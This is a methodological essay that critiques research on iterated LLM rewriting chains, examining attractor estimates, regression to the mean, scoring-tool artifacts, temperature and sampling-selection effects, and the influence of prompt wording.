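I is the intercept and s is the slope. If s is 1, differences between the starting texts survive in full, and if s is 0, the chain has forgotten them. Next, they treated the final text as the start of another 50 steps and applied the same line again, and so on. As long as s lies between −1 and 1, this process approaches the one value that the line leaves unchanged:

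position = I / (1 − s)

strength = 1 − s

Take I = 0.3 and s = 0.4. The position is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 and the strength is 0.6. A text that starts at 1 moves to 0.7 after 50 steps, and the formula predicts 0.58 after 100 and about 0.53 after 150. Each block of 50 steps removes 60% of the remaining distance to 0.5.

The strength therefore depends on the length of the chain. A pull that covers only 1.8% of the remaining distance at each step also gives a strength of 0.6 over 50 steps, but 0.17 over 10.

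The position is most trustworthy when the attraction is strong. When the slope is near 0, the position is roughly the average score of the final texts. As the slope approaches 1, the formula divides by a very small number, so a small change in the slope moves the position a lot. If the intercept I is 0.05, a slope of 0.90 puts the attractor at 0.5 and a slope of 0.95 puts it at 1.0. This may be why one of Perez and colleagues' calculated positions fell outside the range of their graph.

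### An attractor in every condition

All 72 combinations of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition, but the definition makes it hard to get any other result.

The slope of a fitted line equals the correlation between initial and final scores multiplied by the ratio of their spreads (final over initial). Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the slope can only reach 1 if the final scores are at least as spread out as the initial ones. Perez and colleagues chose starting texts to cover the range of each score, which makes that unlikely, at least for toxicity and positivity. A broken scoring tool that returned random numbers would give a slope of about 0, which would count as an attractor of nearly perfect strength.

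Perez and colleagues measure the strength of attraction on a scale from 0 to 1, so their argument depends more on whether a strength of, say, 0.2 or 0.6 can be taken at face value than on whether attractors exist.

### Regression to the mean

Noise in the scores is enough to produce an attractor, even when nothing in the chain is drifting.

Scores can be noisy even though the scoring tools always give the same text the same score. Two sentences with the same meaning can contain different words and so score differently, and 50 rewordings can replace many words. *Back Translation Survey for Improving Text Augmentation* (2021) gives an idea of the size of this effect. Translating English texts into Vietnamese and back left the average VADER score almost unchanged, but the changes in individual texts' scores had a standard deviation of 0.20. For Tatar, the standard deviation was 0.32.

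A score's reliability is the share of its variation that reflects real differences. If the texts' scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 and all the scatter came from wording, these figures would imply a reliability of about 0.92 for Vietnamese and 0.79 for Tatar. These estimates are rough, because some of the scatter must come from mistranslation.

Now suppose that a model rephrases perfectly, so that tone never drifts, and that the reliability is 0.8. Only the real part of each initial score carries over to the final text:

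1. The slope is the real variance divided by the total variance, which is 0.8.
2. Nothing drifts, so the average final score equals the average initial score. Call it m. A fitted line always passes through the two averages, so I = m − 0.8m = 0.2m.
3. The position is 0.2m/0.2 = m, and the strength is 0.2.

The apparent attractor sits exactly at the average of the starting texts. If that average is 0.2, a text that began at 0.7 will end at 0.6 on average, and one that began at −0.3 will end at −0.2, because part of each starting score was due to chance in the wording. On a graph, this looks just like a model that tends to make texts mildly positive.

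To test whether an attractor is real, a researcher can change the average score of the starting texts and run the chains again. A real attractor stays where it is, while one produced by noise moves with the starting texts. If the original texts were picked by score, as in Perez and colleagues' study, the new ones have to come from a different collection or be chosen by some other criterion. Higher-scoring texts from the same collection would raise the sample's average, but chance contributes more to their scores, so later scores fall back toward the average of the whole collection. Perez and colleagues reran Llama 3 8B with 100 starting texts, and 23 of 24 estimates agreed with the originals or came close. But they drew those texts in the same way as the first 20, so the rerun couldn't have revealed an attractor produced by noise.

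Researchers in other fields have made this mistake. In many trials of blood pressure drugs, patients with the highest initial readings improved most, and researchers concluded that the drugs worked better for them. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013) report in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* that the pattern disappeared under an appropriate analysis. When only two measurements are available, they recommend a correction that amounts to dividing s by the reliability, in the notation used here. If the reliability is 0.8, a slope of 0.8 becomes 1 and no longer indicates an attractor.

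In the worked case, the corrected slope is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, so the strength drops from 0.6 to 0.5. If the starting texts averaged 0, the position also moves from 0.5 to 0.6, because noise had biased the estimate toward the starting average. Chiolero and colleagues prefer more than two measurements per subject. A chain of 50 steps already provides them, although the formula uses only the first and the last.

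Economists had a similar argument about whether poor countries were catching up with rich ones. They usually tested this by regressing growth on initial income to see whether poorer countries grew faster. *Galton's fallacy and tests of the convergence hypothesis* (Quah, 1993) showed that the coefficient in such a regression can have either sign while the distribution of incomes stays the same. Likewise, a low slope for chains shows that a text's initial score no longer predicts its final one, but a researcher has to measure the spread of scores to show that the texts have become more alike.

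Noise alone can lower a slope from 1 only to the reliability of the scoring tool, so with a decent tool, a strength of 0.6 in the Perez results is mostly real. Noise can't easily explain the differences between tasks either, because the tasks shared the same starting texts and scoring tools. The finding that looser tasks produce a stronger pull therefore looks safe.

Comparisons between properties are less certain, because the scoring tools differ in reliability. Toxicity had stronger attractors than length, by between 0.24 and 0.47. Classifying toxicity requires judgment that counting characters doesn't, so noise alone would push the results in that direction.

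#### The same graph in an allergy clinic

Acevedo Matos, Sierra Salgado and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Effectiveness of Polymerized House-Dust-Mite Subcutaneous Immunotherapy up to 24 Months*, fitted the same kind of line to patients' symptom and medication scores, which run from 0 to 6. The line had a slope of 0.05 and crossed the no-change line at 2.04, which by the formulas above is an attractor with a strength of 0.95. Acevedo Matos and colleagues interpreted this result as regression to the mean, and pointed out that with such a flat line the crossing point mostly reflects the average final score.

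They could conclude more than that only because they had other measurements. Among patients who started below 2, the score rose by 64%, as if treatment had made them worse, while their quality of life and their own ratings of severity improved. A second scoring tool could provide a similar check in a chain study.

### One line for human and model text

The formula uses a line fitted to changes in human writing to predict changes in model writing. There is good reason to doubt that the two behave alike, because models tend to make fewer edits when they rewrite model-written text than when they rewrite human-written text. *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Text Detection* (2025) uses this difference to detect machine-written text.

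Suppose a model replaces the writer's phrasing with its own at the first step, moving every human text 60% of the way toward 0.5, and from then on only swaps synonyms. Texts that began at 0 and 1 move to 0.3 and 0.7 at the first step and are still there at step 50. The fitted line has I = 0.3 and s = 0.4, as in the worked case, so the formula wrongly predicts that the texts will converge on 0.5.

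Real chains can stall in this way when they enter a loop and stop approaching anything. Geng and colleagues saw short loops with greedy decoding and in some of their chains at temperature 0.7, though others at that temperature kept drifting.

It's easy to test for this by fitting one line from step 0 to step 25 and another from step 25 to step 50. The formula assumes the two lines are the same, but in the example the first has a slope of 0.4 and the second a slope of 1.

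### When scores split into two groups

A straight line with a slope other than 1 has only one fixed point. But the positivity scores of both Llama models ended up in two separate groups, while those of the other models formed one.

Suppose the starting texts are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and every chain ends at either −0.9 or 0.9. Three quarters of the chains end on the side where they began. The fitted line then has a slope of about 0.68 and an intercept of 0. The formula therefore gives an attractor of strength 0.32 at 0, a neutral tone, even though no chain ends there.

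In one of the study's clearest differences between models, Llama 3 8B had a significantly lower position for positivity than four of the other five. If its scores formed two groups, this could mean either that its texts were generally less cheerful or that more of its chains ended up in the negative group. The distinction would matter to someone deciding whether to let the model rewrite customer reviews.

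The scoring may partly explain the two groups. Perez and colleagues used VADER through the Python toolkit NLTK, whose published source code converts the total x of a text's word ratings into a score of x/√(x² + 15). Ten sentences with a total of 1 each would score 0.25 separately, but 0.93 when combined into one text with a total of 10. Long texts with even a slight positive or negative tilt therefore score near 1 or −1, and a moderate difference between two kinds of text can look very large.

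NLTK's documentation describes the tool as scoring sentences, and VADER's *Python Code Example* recommends splitting longer texts into sentences first, but Perez and colleagues describe a single score for each text. They also call their four properties "orthogonal" (independent of one another), but with this formula a model that lengthens texts will make them look more emotional. Length can't fully explain the Llama results, since Llama 3 8B made texts shorter on average. Scoring by sentence would show whether the two groups still appear.

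### Floors

With nearly every model and task, toxicity scores fell almost at once to a narrow peak at 0. This is the strongest attraction in the study, and it's convincing in one sense, because no plausible amount of noise would bring every text to the same score. But 0 is the lowest possible score, and once texts reach it, the slope is close to 0 whatever else happens to them.

Deleting one word may be enough to bring a text's toxicity score to the floor. Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?* reports that the Detoxify classifier gives "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" a toxicity of 99.70%, but only 0.05% without the word "stupid". Insults aren't the only thing that raises the score, since a sexist remark with no rude words gets 91%. Unitary also warns that the classifier may behave unexpectedly on text unlike the online comments it was trained on, and polished model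 prose surely differs from those comments.

GPT-3.5's rephrased version of the veteran's message, for example, drops the name-calling, but the writer still accuses the recipient of arrogance and insincerity and still ends the friendship. A low toxicity score for that text would be correct by Detoxify's definition, but it wouldn't mean that the model had made the message kind. The "continue" chain changed the message far more, turning it into a eulogy, and a score near 0 for both texts would hide that difference.

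Most of the starting texts were also news articles and abstracts, which presumably had toxicity scores close to 0 from the beginning. If so, the toxicity slope depends on a handful of comments.

Difficulty doesn't have this floor problem, but it can change for trivial reasons. The index rises by 0.4 years of schooling for each extra word in the average sentence, so a model that joins 15-word sentences in pairs raises the score by about six years without using harder words.

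The simplest protection against all of this is to read the texts. Perez and colleagues provide a companion website that displays all 50 texts of any chain. Human readers can also replace the software. Ghafouri and Ferrara gave participants either original texts or versions that had passed through 100 steps. A study of tone could ask readers to rate both without telling them which was which.

### How much the comparisons between models show

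Perez and colleagues then tested which models and tasks produced different attractors. For each property, they fitted a Bayesian statistical model to the estimated positions and treated a difference as significant if its 95% interval excluded zero. They used standard normal priors, which assume that each effect probably lies between about −2 and 2. These priors are the researchers' assumptions about effect sizes, not the language models' priors.

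The difference between two such effects has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. Before seeing any data, its 95% interval therefore runs from −2.77 to 2.77. The reported intervals for one pair of models, GPT-4o mini minus Llama 3 8B, are:

| Property | 95% interval for the difference in position | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | −0.003 to 0.005 | 0.008 |
| Positivity | 0.20 to 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Difficulty | −3.00 to 2.44 | 5.44 |
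| Length | −1.84 to 3.70 | 5.54 |
| Prior alone, for any property | −2.77 to 2.77 | 5.54 |

For difficulty and length, the intervals are about as wide as the prior alone implies, so the data added almost no information. The same is true of the other pairs of models. The likely reason is a mismatch of scale. If lengths were entered in characters, positions would be in the hundreds or thousands, and a prior scaled for effects of one or two characters would be far too narrow. The fit would then attribute nearly all the variation to noise.

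So the lack of significant differences in difficulty and length is not evidence that the models agree. In the graphs, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B shorten texts on average, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral lengthen them. Rescaling the positions before the fit or widening the priors would probably fix the problem.

The positivity interval is informative but probably too narrow. Each fit treated 18 estimated positions (six models times three tasks) as exact, so it left out the uncertainty from having only 20 starting texts. The toxicity interval is tiny because every model had reached the bottom of the toxicity scale.

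### Predicting step 50 from the first ten

Perez and colleagues tested their formula by estimating each attractor from the first 10 steps alone and comparing it with the texts at step 50. Judging by eye, they found that the scores had moved toward the predicted positions and that the final spread seemed to match the predicted strength.

Regression to the mean doesn't shift or narrow the overall distribution of scores, so noise can't explain the cases where the distribution visibly moved toward the prediction. Those shifts also mean that the formula did more than describe the data used to fit it.

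But the model that changes human texts once and then only swaps synonyms would pass the same test. Its scores at step 50 would be closer to 0.5 and less spread out than at the start, as a fit to the first 10 steps predicts, even though only synonyms had changed since step 1. The test also used the same starting texts for the prediction and the outcome, so it can't show whether different texts would lead to the same attractor.

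A stricter version would fit the line to other starting texts, then use the formula to predict each chain's score at step 50 from its score at step 10. The baseline would be a prediction that the score doesn't change after step 10. If the formula is no more accurate than this baseline, the chains have stopped moving and are not heading toward the calculated position.

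## Temperature and the choice of outputs

The text in a chain can stop changing because it has reached a form the model tends to reproduce, or because the software almost always picks the most likely token. Sampling settings such as temperature are part of the transition rule, so they can affect how fast the text changes and what the chain ends with.

### One model, four endpoints

Suppose texts come in only two kinds, A and B. At temperature 1, one step turns an A text into a B text with probability 0.2, and a B text into an A text with probability 0.1. B texts then make up 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or 67%, of the endpoint distribution.

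At temperature 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. For an A text, squaring turns the probabilities of "stay" and "move" from 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.64 and 0.04, so the chance of moving becomes 0.04/0.68, or 0.059. For a B text, it becomes 0.012. Both moves become rarer, but the chance of moving away from B falls proportionally more.

| Temperature | A to B | B to A | B's share of the endpoint | Steps to halve the influence of the start |
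|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 57% | Under 1 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 67% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.059 | 0.012 | 83% | 9 |
| 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.0002 | 96% | 171 |
| Near 0 | 0 | 0 | Whatever it was at the start | Never |

Lowering the sampling temperature increases the chain's lean from 2:1 to about 25:1, with no change to the model or the instruction. It also makes the lean harder to see, because the chains converge more slowly. At temperature 0.25, 82% of the initial difference between chains remains after 50 steps, so a researcher who stopped there would report that the starting text matters and the chains barely converge. That is true of the first 50 steps, but the chains would eventually reach the same distribution whatever their starting text.

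### Why real text is harder to predict

The table treats a whole rewrite as a single choice, but the software applies temperature to one token at a time. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves that applying temperature to each token is not equivalent to applying it to the whole text, because token-level sampling rescales the probabilities at each position without accounting for the text that could follow each token.

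Suppose the first token of a two-token answer is X with probability 0.4 or Y with probability 0.6. After X, two continuations are equally likely, while after Y one of the two has probability 0.9. Squaring the probabilities of complete answers and renormalizing gives answers that begin with X a total probability of 21%. Sampling each token at temperature 0.5 gives them 31%, because the first token's probabilities are adjusted without accounting for how uncertain the continuation of X is. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives the same figures (0.213 and 0.308) for its own two-token example.

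A bigger problem for chain studies is that researchers usually measure categories, such as hedged or assertive, that each contain many wordings. Suppose that at temperature 1 the next word is "may", "might" or "could" with probability 0.2 each, or "will" with probability 0.4. The model then hedges 60% of the time. At temperature 0.5 it hedges 43% of the time, and with greedy decoding it never hedges, because "will" is the most likely word. Lowering the temperature can therefore reverse the preference a model shows at temperature 1 instead of exaggerating it.

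Most studies also set top-p, which limits sampling to the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the two-state example, a top-p of 0.95 changes nothing at temperature 1. A top-p of 0.9 removes the move from B to A, since staying at B already has probability 0.9. A chain that reaches B then never leaves, so B's share of the endpoint rises from 67% to 100%. Real text offers far more routes between states, so the effect should be smaller, but removing rare tokens may still prevent the rare changes that would move a chain to a different state.

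### What heat did to rewriting chains

Perez and colleagues ran their main experiment at temperature 0.8 with a top-p of 0.95, then varied the temperature for one model, Llama 3 8B. Higher temperatures strengthened the attraction when the instruction was to rephrase or take inspiration from the text, but not when it was to continue it. They interpret this to mean that a higher temperature loosens the constraints on what the model can write, which matters only when the task is already constrained.

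The two-state example suggests a simpler explanation. Chains run at a higher temperature change more at each step, so less of the starting difference remains at step 50 and the measured strength rises. A model that continues a text writes something new at every step even at low temperature, so there is little of the start left for a higher temperature to erase. Some of the increase may also come from noise in the scores. If the scoring tool misjudges the original wording, a low-temperature chain that keeps most of that wording also keeps the error, while a high-temperature chain loses the error as it replaces the wording.

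The visible effect was mainly on strength rather than position. This mildly supports reading the position as a property of the model, though the evidence comes from graphs of a single small model from 2024.

The same speed is a drawback when the aim is to preserve a text. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models repeatedly translate texts from English into another language and back. In one chain, 100 round trips through Thai at the model's default settings turned a news item about a lorry driver fined for losing a load of slabs into a story about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it and caused an explosion.

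In their temperature test, Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly translated 30 news articles into French and back, at five temperatures from almost zero to 1. To measure factual accuracy, software split each text into claims, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked them against the original article. At the lowest temperature, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two round trips and then held steady. It fell faster at higher temperatures, and at temperature 1 it was still falling when the chains ended.

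Mohamed and colleagues recommend low temperatures to limit distortion, which is sensible for a translation service but poor advice for a study of endpoints. A chain that settles after two steps close to where it began shows that the model can reproduce an article under those settings, but it provides almost no evidence of what the model would write if the article constrained it less.

### The paraphrase cycle

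The best-known claim that chains end in a loop comes from *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). They asked eight models from 2024 to paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 steps, and ran four of the models on 400 Chinese sentences. Each paraphrase resembled the one from two steps earlier. For example, a sentence that began "In this way" and described the filibuster as a "safeguard" at step 7 changed to "In this manner" and "protection" at step 8, then changed back at step 9.

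They measured this with an edit distance d, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another and scales the count to run from 0 (identical) to 1. Their periodicity score is:

score = 1 − average of d(text(t), text(t−2)), for t from 3 to 15

A score of 1 means that every text exactly repeats the one from two steps before. Wang and colleagues put the distance between a text and a direct paraphrase of it at 0.68, so a chain that kept producing new wordings would score around 0.32.

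| Model | Periodicity score, English sentences |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.72 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.60 |

The full grid of distances between steps supports a cycle, because the even-numbered texts resemble one another more than they resemble the odd-numbered ones. The score alone can't establish a cycle, because a chain that stops changing also scores 1. A better summary number would subtract the similarity between neighbouring texts from the similarity between texts two steps apart, which gives zero for such a chain.

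Wang and colleagues attribute the cycle to paraphrasing being reversible: if one text is a good paraphrase of another, the reverse is also true. They also found high scores on paragraphs for other reversible tasks, including polishing (0.86) and translation into Chinese and back (0.87). The translation result is not very surprising, because the instruction itself alternates and the score shows only that a round trip returns roughly the same text.

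In a further test, the model saw both its current input and the text before it, and had to write something different from both. The cycle lengthened from two steps to three. This suggests that the model has a small stock of favoured wordings and returns to one as soon as the instruction allows. If so, the model supplies only the wordings, while the requirement to differ from the input determines the cycle's length.

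#### Attempts to break it

Wang and colleagues raised the temperature for GPT-4o mini from 0.6 to 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5. The texts varied more at higher temperatures, but the two-step pattern remained. Temperatures above 1.5 produced nonsense. The pattern also remained when they switched randomly between prompts and between models.

They then edited 5% of the text after every step. Without edits the score was 0.77. Replacing words with synonyms lowered it to 0.73, inserting or deleting words at random to 0.66, and swapping words to 0.62. They concluded that small changes in vocabulary leave a chain in its cycle and that only structural changes can move it out.

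The edits themselves may account for some of these drops. If the score compares texts after editing, both texts in each pair contain their own 5% of changes, so the score could fall by up to about 0.10 even for a perfect cycle. Synonym replacement lowered the score by less than that, which suggests that the model undid some of the changes. Insertions and deletions lowered it by 0.11, which is close to what the edits alone could produce. The ranking of the three methods is therefore weak evidence about why the cycle persists.

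### How much of the cycle is selection?

A more serious complication is that Wang and colleagues' transition rule included a filter that ordinary use of a chatbot doesn't have. At each step, they generated ten paraphrases at temperature 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9, and by default passed on the most probable one.

Keeping the most probable of ten independent samples is a strong filter. On average, the sample kept will be more probable than about 91% of what the model would write under the same settings. In the two-state example, where staying put is always the most probable output, a chain at A would move to B only if all ten samples were moves. At temperature 1 the chance of that is 0.2 to the power of ten, or about one in ten million. Raising the temperature to 2 increases it only to one in 59,000. Real paraphrases have far more than two options, so the filter is less absolute for them, but it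 still counteracts a higher temperature. If the temperature test kept the default selection, it showed only that the cycle persists when the temperature is raised and the filter then removes most of the effect.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of selection by passing on the candidate with the lowest perplexity, the one with the highest, or one chosen at random. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model, so choosing the lowest is close to their default. Choosing the highest weakened the cycle but lost more of the original meaning. Choosing at random also weakened the cycle and preserved meaning much better, so they recommend it.

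The random rule is useful as a control condition as well as a remedy. Picking one of ten independent samples at random is the same as sampling once, so the gap between the random rule and the lowest-perplexity rule is the effect of selection. But the random rule may not be a clean control, because Wang and colleagues describe producing the ten candidates by setting the number of "search beams" to ten. Beam search keeps the most probable partial texts at each step, so if the software worked that way, even a random candidate came from a group already selected for high probability.

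They also found that the ten candidates became more alike as the chains went on. This would leave the filter little to choose between, but it doesn't show that selection is unimportant, because the filter may have caused it. Passing on the most predictable text at every step is likely to lead to texts that have only one obvious paraphrase.

Geng and colleagues used almost the same settings (temperature 0.7, top-p 0.9) and sampled once per step. Their GPT-4o mini chains produced an average of 24 to 31 different sentences in 50 steps, depending on the type of text, and 104 to 163 in 500. In the last 50 of those 500 steps, between two thirds and three quarters of the chains were still producing sentences they had not produced before, and only 5% to 11% had narrowed to three sentences or fewer.

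That result is compatible with the cycle, because Geng and colleagues counted any difference in wording as a new sentence. A periodicity score of 0.83 leaves 17% of the characters free to differ, which is enough for every sentence to be new. Most of their long chains also kept returning to a core of about ten sentences. With sampling, Qwen2.5 7B still looped between "begin" and "start" for all 50 steps. Llama 3.1 8B, which had also looped with greedy decoding, instead expanded "We begin with a prologue" into a long sentence about background information, a solid foundation and events unfolding in a logical way.

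The tendency to return to a few wordings is probably real for some models, but selection probably accounts for much of how tight and universal the cycle looked. The scores in the table describe each model together with the filter, so they shouldn't be used to predict how often a model would repeat itself in ordinary paraphrasing. Computing the periodicity score for chains with one sample per step, at several temperatures, would take little compute and resolve most of the uncertainty.

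### Experiments from 2026 that found little effect

Several recent experiments varied the temperature and reported that their main results held. None of them measured the endpoint of a rewriting chain.

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let three copies of a model talk freely for 200 rounds at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.9, 1.2 and 2. They converted each block of ten rounds into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how far the conversation had moved from its opening. No temperature reliably widened the range of meanings. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 multiplied the vocabulary of one model, Phi-4, by about 36, but the conversation's distance from its opening fell from 0.15 to 0.02.

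This is good evidence that raising the temperature doesn't produce new ideas, but it doesn't show that temperature has no effect, since the distance fell by almost nine tenths. The 36-fold increase in vocabulary probably means that much of the text no longer made sense, and an embedding may place one piece of gibberish close to another. Each condition also had only three runs, which could have missed a moderate benefit from a smaller increase in temperature. The models in these conversations had a memory of earlier rounds, unlike those in a transmission chain.

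In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked models to write out the probability that a traveller would choose each of 300 airports. Their main conclusions held at ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1 and under greedy decoding, but the highest probability, the spread of the distribution and the share held by the top five airports changed significantly with temperature in all six settings they tested. The overlap between the top five airports in repeated answers fell from 0.93 at temperature 0.2 to 0.81 at temperature 1.

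Probabilities that the model states as numbers should be stable across temperatures, because temperature only affects how the model writes them down. In a chain, the model has to act on its probabilities by producing one text, and temperature changes which text it produces.

In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), Helzner tested whether temperature changes how closely a model's choices follow expected utility, the standard rule for weighing outcomes by probability and value. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each sorted insurance claims and chose between gambles. Helzner detected an effect in two of the four combinations of model and task. The choices were separate, with no feedback, so a shift too small to detect here could still build up over a 50-step chain.

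*Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) reports on groups of models that try to agree on a name for something. The effect of temperature on convergence varied by model. With one model, higher temperatures slowed agreement, as expected. With another, they sped it up, and at a temperature of 0.05 the group still had about seven competing words after 90,000 steps. With a third, temperature made little difference. A naming game isn't a rewriting chain, but these results show that a temperature test on one model can't replace a test on another.

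### Choosing settings for a study

Temperature 1 is the best-justified reference setting because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Developers train a base model to match how often each token follows a given text, so sampling from it at temperature 1 should roughly reproduce those frequencies. Temperature 1 also suits chains meant to recover a Bayesian prior, because the theorem assumes learners that sample from their posterior, and any other temperature would distort that sampling. Top-p should also be 1, because a lower value cuts off part of the distribution.

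Instruction tuning weakens this claim. It rewards a model for giving good answers, not for giving each answer in proportion to how common it is. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model's outputs became less varied during such training, a problem known as mode collapse. If tuning only squared the probabilities, a tuned model at temperature 1 would behave like its base model at 0.5, and the two-state chain would end at 83% B instead of 67%.

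Doubling the temperature would then undo the effect, but tuning does more than sharpen the distribution uniformly. Perez and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B. The tuned versions had attractors at shorter and more difficult texts, and the pull toward the attractor was stronger for toxicity but weaker for difficulty. Uniform sharpening can't easily explain changes in opposite directions. For a tuned model, then, temperature 1 is a convention that adds no further distortion, and the chain's endpoint at that temperature describes the tuned model.

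Comparing models is also difficult because, as Geng and colleagues point out, the same temperature above zero isn't equivalent across models. If one model's outputs end up more cheerful than another's at 0.8, the gap could reflect how sharply each model's probabilities are peaked. Running both models over a range of temperatures guards against this, because a difference that holds across the whole range is much more convincing than one at a single setting.

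A reasonable minimum would be the following runs:

- Temperature 1 with top-p at 1 and one sample per step, as the reference.
- A cooler setting such as 0.5, with more steps. In the two-state example, the cooler chain needs nearly five times as many to forget its start.
- The settings of the actual product, if the study is meant to say something about text in circulation.
- Greedy decoding, as a way to find loops and not as an estimate of the endpoint.

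Runs at higher temperatures are worth adding only if people can still understand the texts. If researchers select among candidate outputs for any reason, they also need a run in which the selection is random.

Researchers who run transmission chains should report the exact model version, the temperature, top-p and any other limits on token sampling, the number of candidates per step, how they generated the candidates and the rule for choosing one. They should also note any setting that the provider fixes or hides, and whether repeated greedy runs gave identical texts, since hardware can cause some variation even with greedy decoding. If the chains alternate between two wordings, scores from the last step reflect only one of them, so the results should cover at least the last two steps.

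## Instructions: the model's preference or the prompt's

A chain applies its instruction at every step, so a single word such as "important" or "original" can shape the text fifty times in a fifty-step chain. If the chain ends in bland prose, the model may prefer bland prose, or it may have written that way to satisfy the instruction. Researchers usually check by rewording the instruction and rerunning the chain, but this rules out less than it seems to.

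### Rewording an instruction and changing the task

Perez and colleagues tried five new phrasings for each of their three tasks on Llama 3 8B and found much the same attractors as before. But the phrasings barely differ. One prompt for the rephrasing task says "rephrase it, keeping its meaning intact", and another says "reword this text without changing its meaning". The test shows that the result for this model didn't depend on the exact wording, but a different request could still have changed it.

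The test also gets easier to pass the more the phrasing matters. Perez and colleagues called a result robust if the original estimate fell within about one standard deviation of the five new ones, and that range widens as the new estimates spread out. A better test would compare the spread among phrasings with the difference the study reports. If five phrasings put one model's attractor anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, a gap of 0.2 between two models is weak evidence that the models differ.

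Changing the task had a much clearer effect. The table gives 95% intervals for the resulting differences in strength (how much of the initial variation a chain erases, from 0 to 1) and in the position of the positivity attractor (from −1 to 1).

| Comparison | Strength | Position for positivity |
|---|---|---|
| "Continue" minus "rephrase" | 0.22 to 0.42 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| "Take inspiration" minus "rephrase" | 0.04 to 0.24 | 0.11 to 0.47 |
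| Most different pair of models | 0.07 to 0.35 (GPT-3.5 minus GPT-4o mini) | 0.20 to 0.70 (GPT-4o mini minus Llama 3 8B) |

The task seems to matter more for how strongly a chain converges, and the model more for how cheerful the endpoint is. This is tentative, since the intervals overlap and the largest difference among 15 pairs tends to be overestimated. The statistical model also assumes that switching tasks affects every language model equally, so it can't detect one that behaves like the others when rephrasing text but differently when continuing it.

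The three tasks differ in more than how much freedom they allow, so Perez and colleagues also varied freedom alone. They told Llama 3 8B to write a new text inspired by the old one, making "very minor", "a few small", "moderate", "notable" or "radical" changes. The more change the instruction allowed, the stronger the attraction, except for length. They suggest that length is an exception because "minor changes" refers to a text's meaning and doesn't limit its length. An instruction restricts some properties and not others, so a researcher studying tone can't assume that "without modifying its meaning" keeps the tone from changing.

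Part of the graded result is to be expected whatever the model prefers, because bigger changes at each step erase more of the starting text, as a higher temperature also does. The attractor's position is more informative than its strength, but Perez and colleagues discuss only the strength. Comparing the position across instructions from "very minor" to "radical" would show whether the wording helps determine where the chain ends up or only how fast it gets there.

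### How much a strict instruction prevents

Mohamed and colleagues also compared three prompts for their translation chains, using the same small Llama model as in their temperature test. The simplest was just a request for a translation. Their standard prompt described the model as a translation expert and required it to preserve all the original meaning. The strictest added a list of rules, including one against adding, omitting or changing any detail. Stricter prompts preserved more of the wording and the facts.

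The simplest prompt was also the only one that didn't forbid an introduction. If a model opens with "Here is the translation", that sentence becomes part of the text, and every later step translates it too. Some of the damage under the simple prompt may therefore come from these added introductions. The other two prompts both forbade them, so the gap between those two is better evidence that strictness itself helps.

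In a separate experiment, Mohamed and colleagues gave models a strict instruction to rephrase articles while preserving their full meaning, and the texts still lost factual accuracy over 100 steps. The models weren't told to change facts, but the loss isn't necessarily a preference either, because small random mistakes would also add up. A researcher could tell the two apart by running many chains from the same article. If the loss reflects a preference, the same facts should change in the same direction across chains, whereas random mistakes should differ between them.

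Wang and colleagues found that paraphrasing chains alternate between two wordings, and they tried to break the cycle by changing the prompt. Switching at random between four prompts didn't work, but the prompts were nearly the same, telling the model to "paraphrase", "rephrase", "rewrite" or "polish" the text. The researchers also gave GPT-4o mini a long prompt that called for varied vocabulary and sentence structure, which lowered the periodicity score from 0.80 to 0.67. A chain that kept producing new wordings would score about 0.32, so roughly three quarters of the excess over that level remained.

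The model saw only the current text, so it could vary the wording of that text, as the prompt demanded, and still return to what it had written two steps earlier. The cycle's persistence under this prompt therefore doesn't establish that it comes from the model itself or that no instruction can remove it. Other prompts seem to change the type of endpoint. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), which studies models that repeatedly rewrite computer programs, describes earlier work in which the prompt affected whether the code settled on one version or alternated among a few.

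### Two readings of a loose instruction

Suppose that chains drift much further under "create a new original text by taking inspiration from this text" than under "rephrase". The looser instruction may let the model express preferences that the tighter one suppresses. Or the model may just be following the prompt, since writing something "original" requires moving away from the source. A conscientious human writer would move away from it too, and after fifty rounds little of it would probably remain.

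The "continue" task may request even more. The model outputs only the continuation, so the original text is gone after one step. From then on the model keeps adding to the end of something that already has an ending. The eulogy that GPT-3.5 reached from an angry message reads like this, with one farewell after another. Mistral 7B did something similar with posts about making a board game accessible. Between one step and the next, the number of hashtags jumped from 12 to 283, and much later the text was little more than hashtags with brief descriptions. Social media posts often end in hashtags, so a model that keeps extending the end of a post could well arrive there without any fondness for them. (Perez and colleagues removed the hashtags before their main analysis.)

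Ghafouri and Ferrara's instruction to share "the important parts" raises the same problem for facts. They tracked 26 details of an invented news article about library renovations. After 100 steps, 8.8 survived on average, with most of the loss in the first 20 steps. Names, places and the budget lasted better than percentages, quotations and hedges. To follow the instruction, the model had to leave out some details. It chose which ones, although many human editors might make the same choice.

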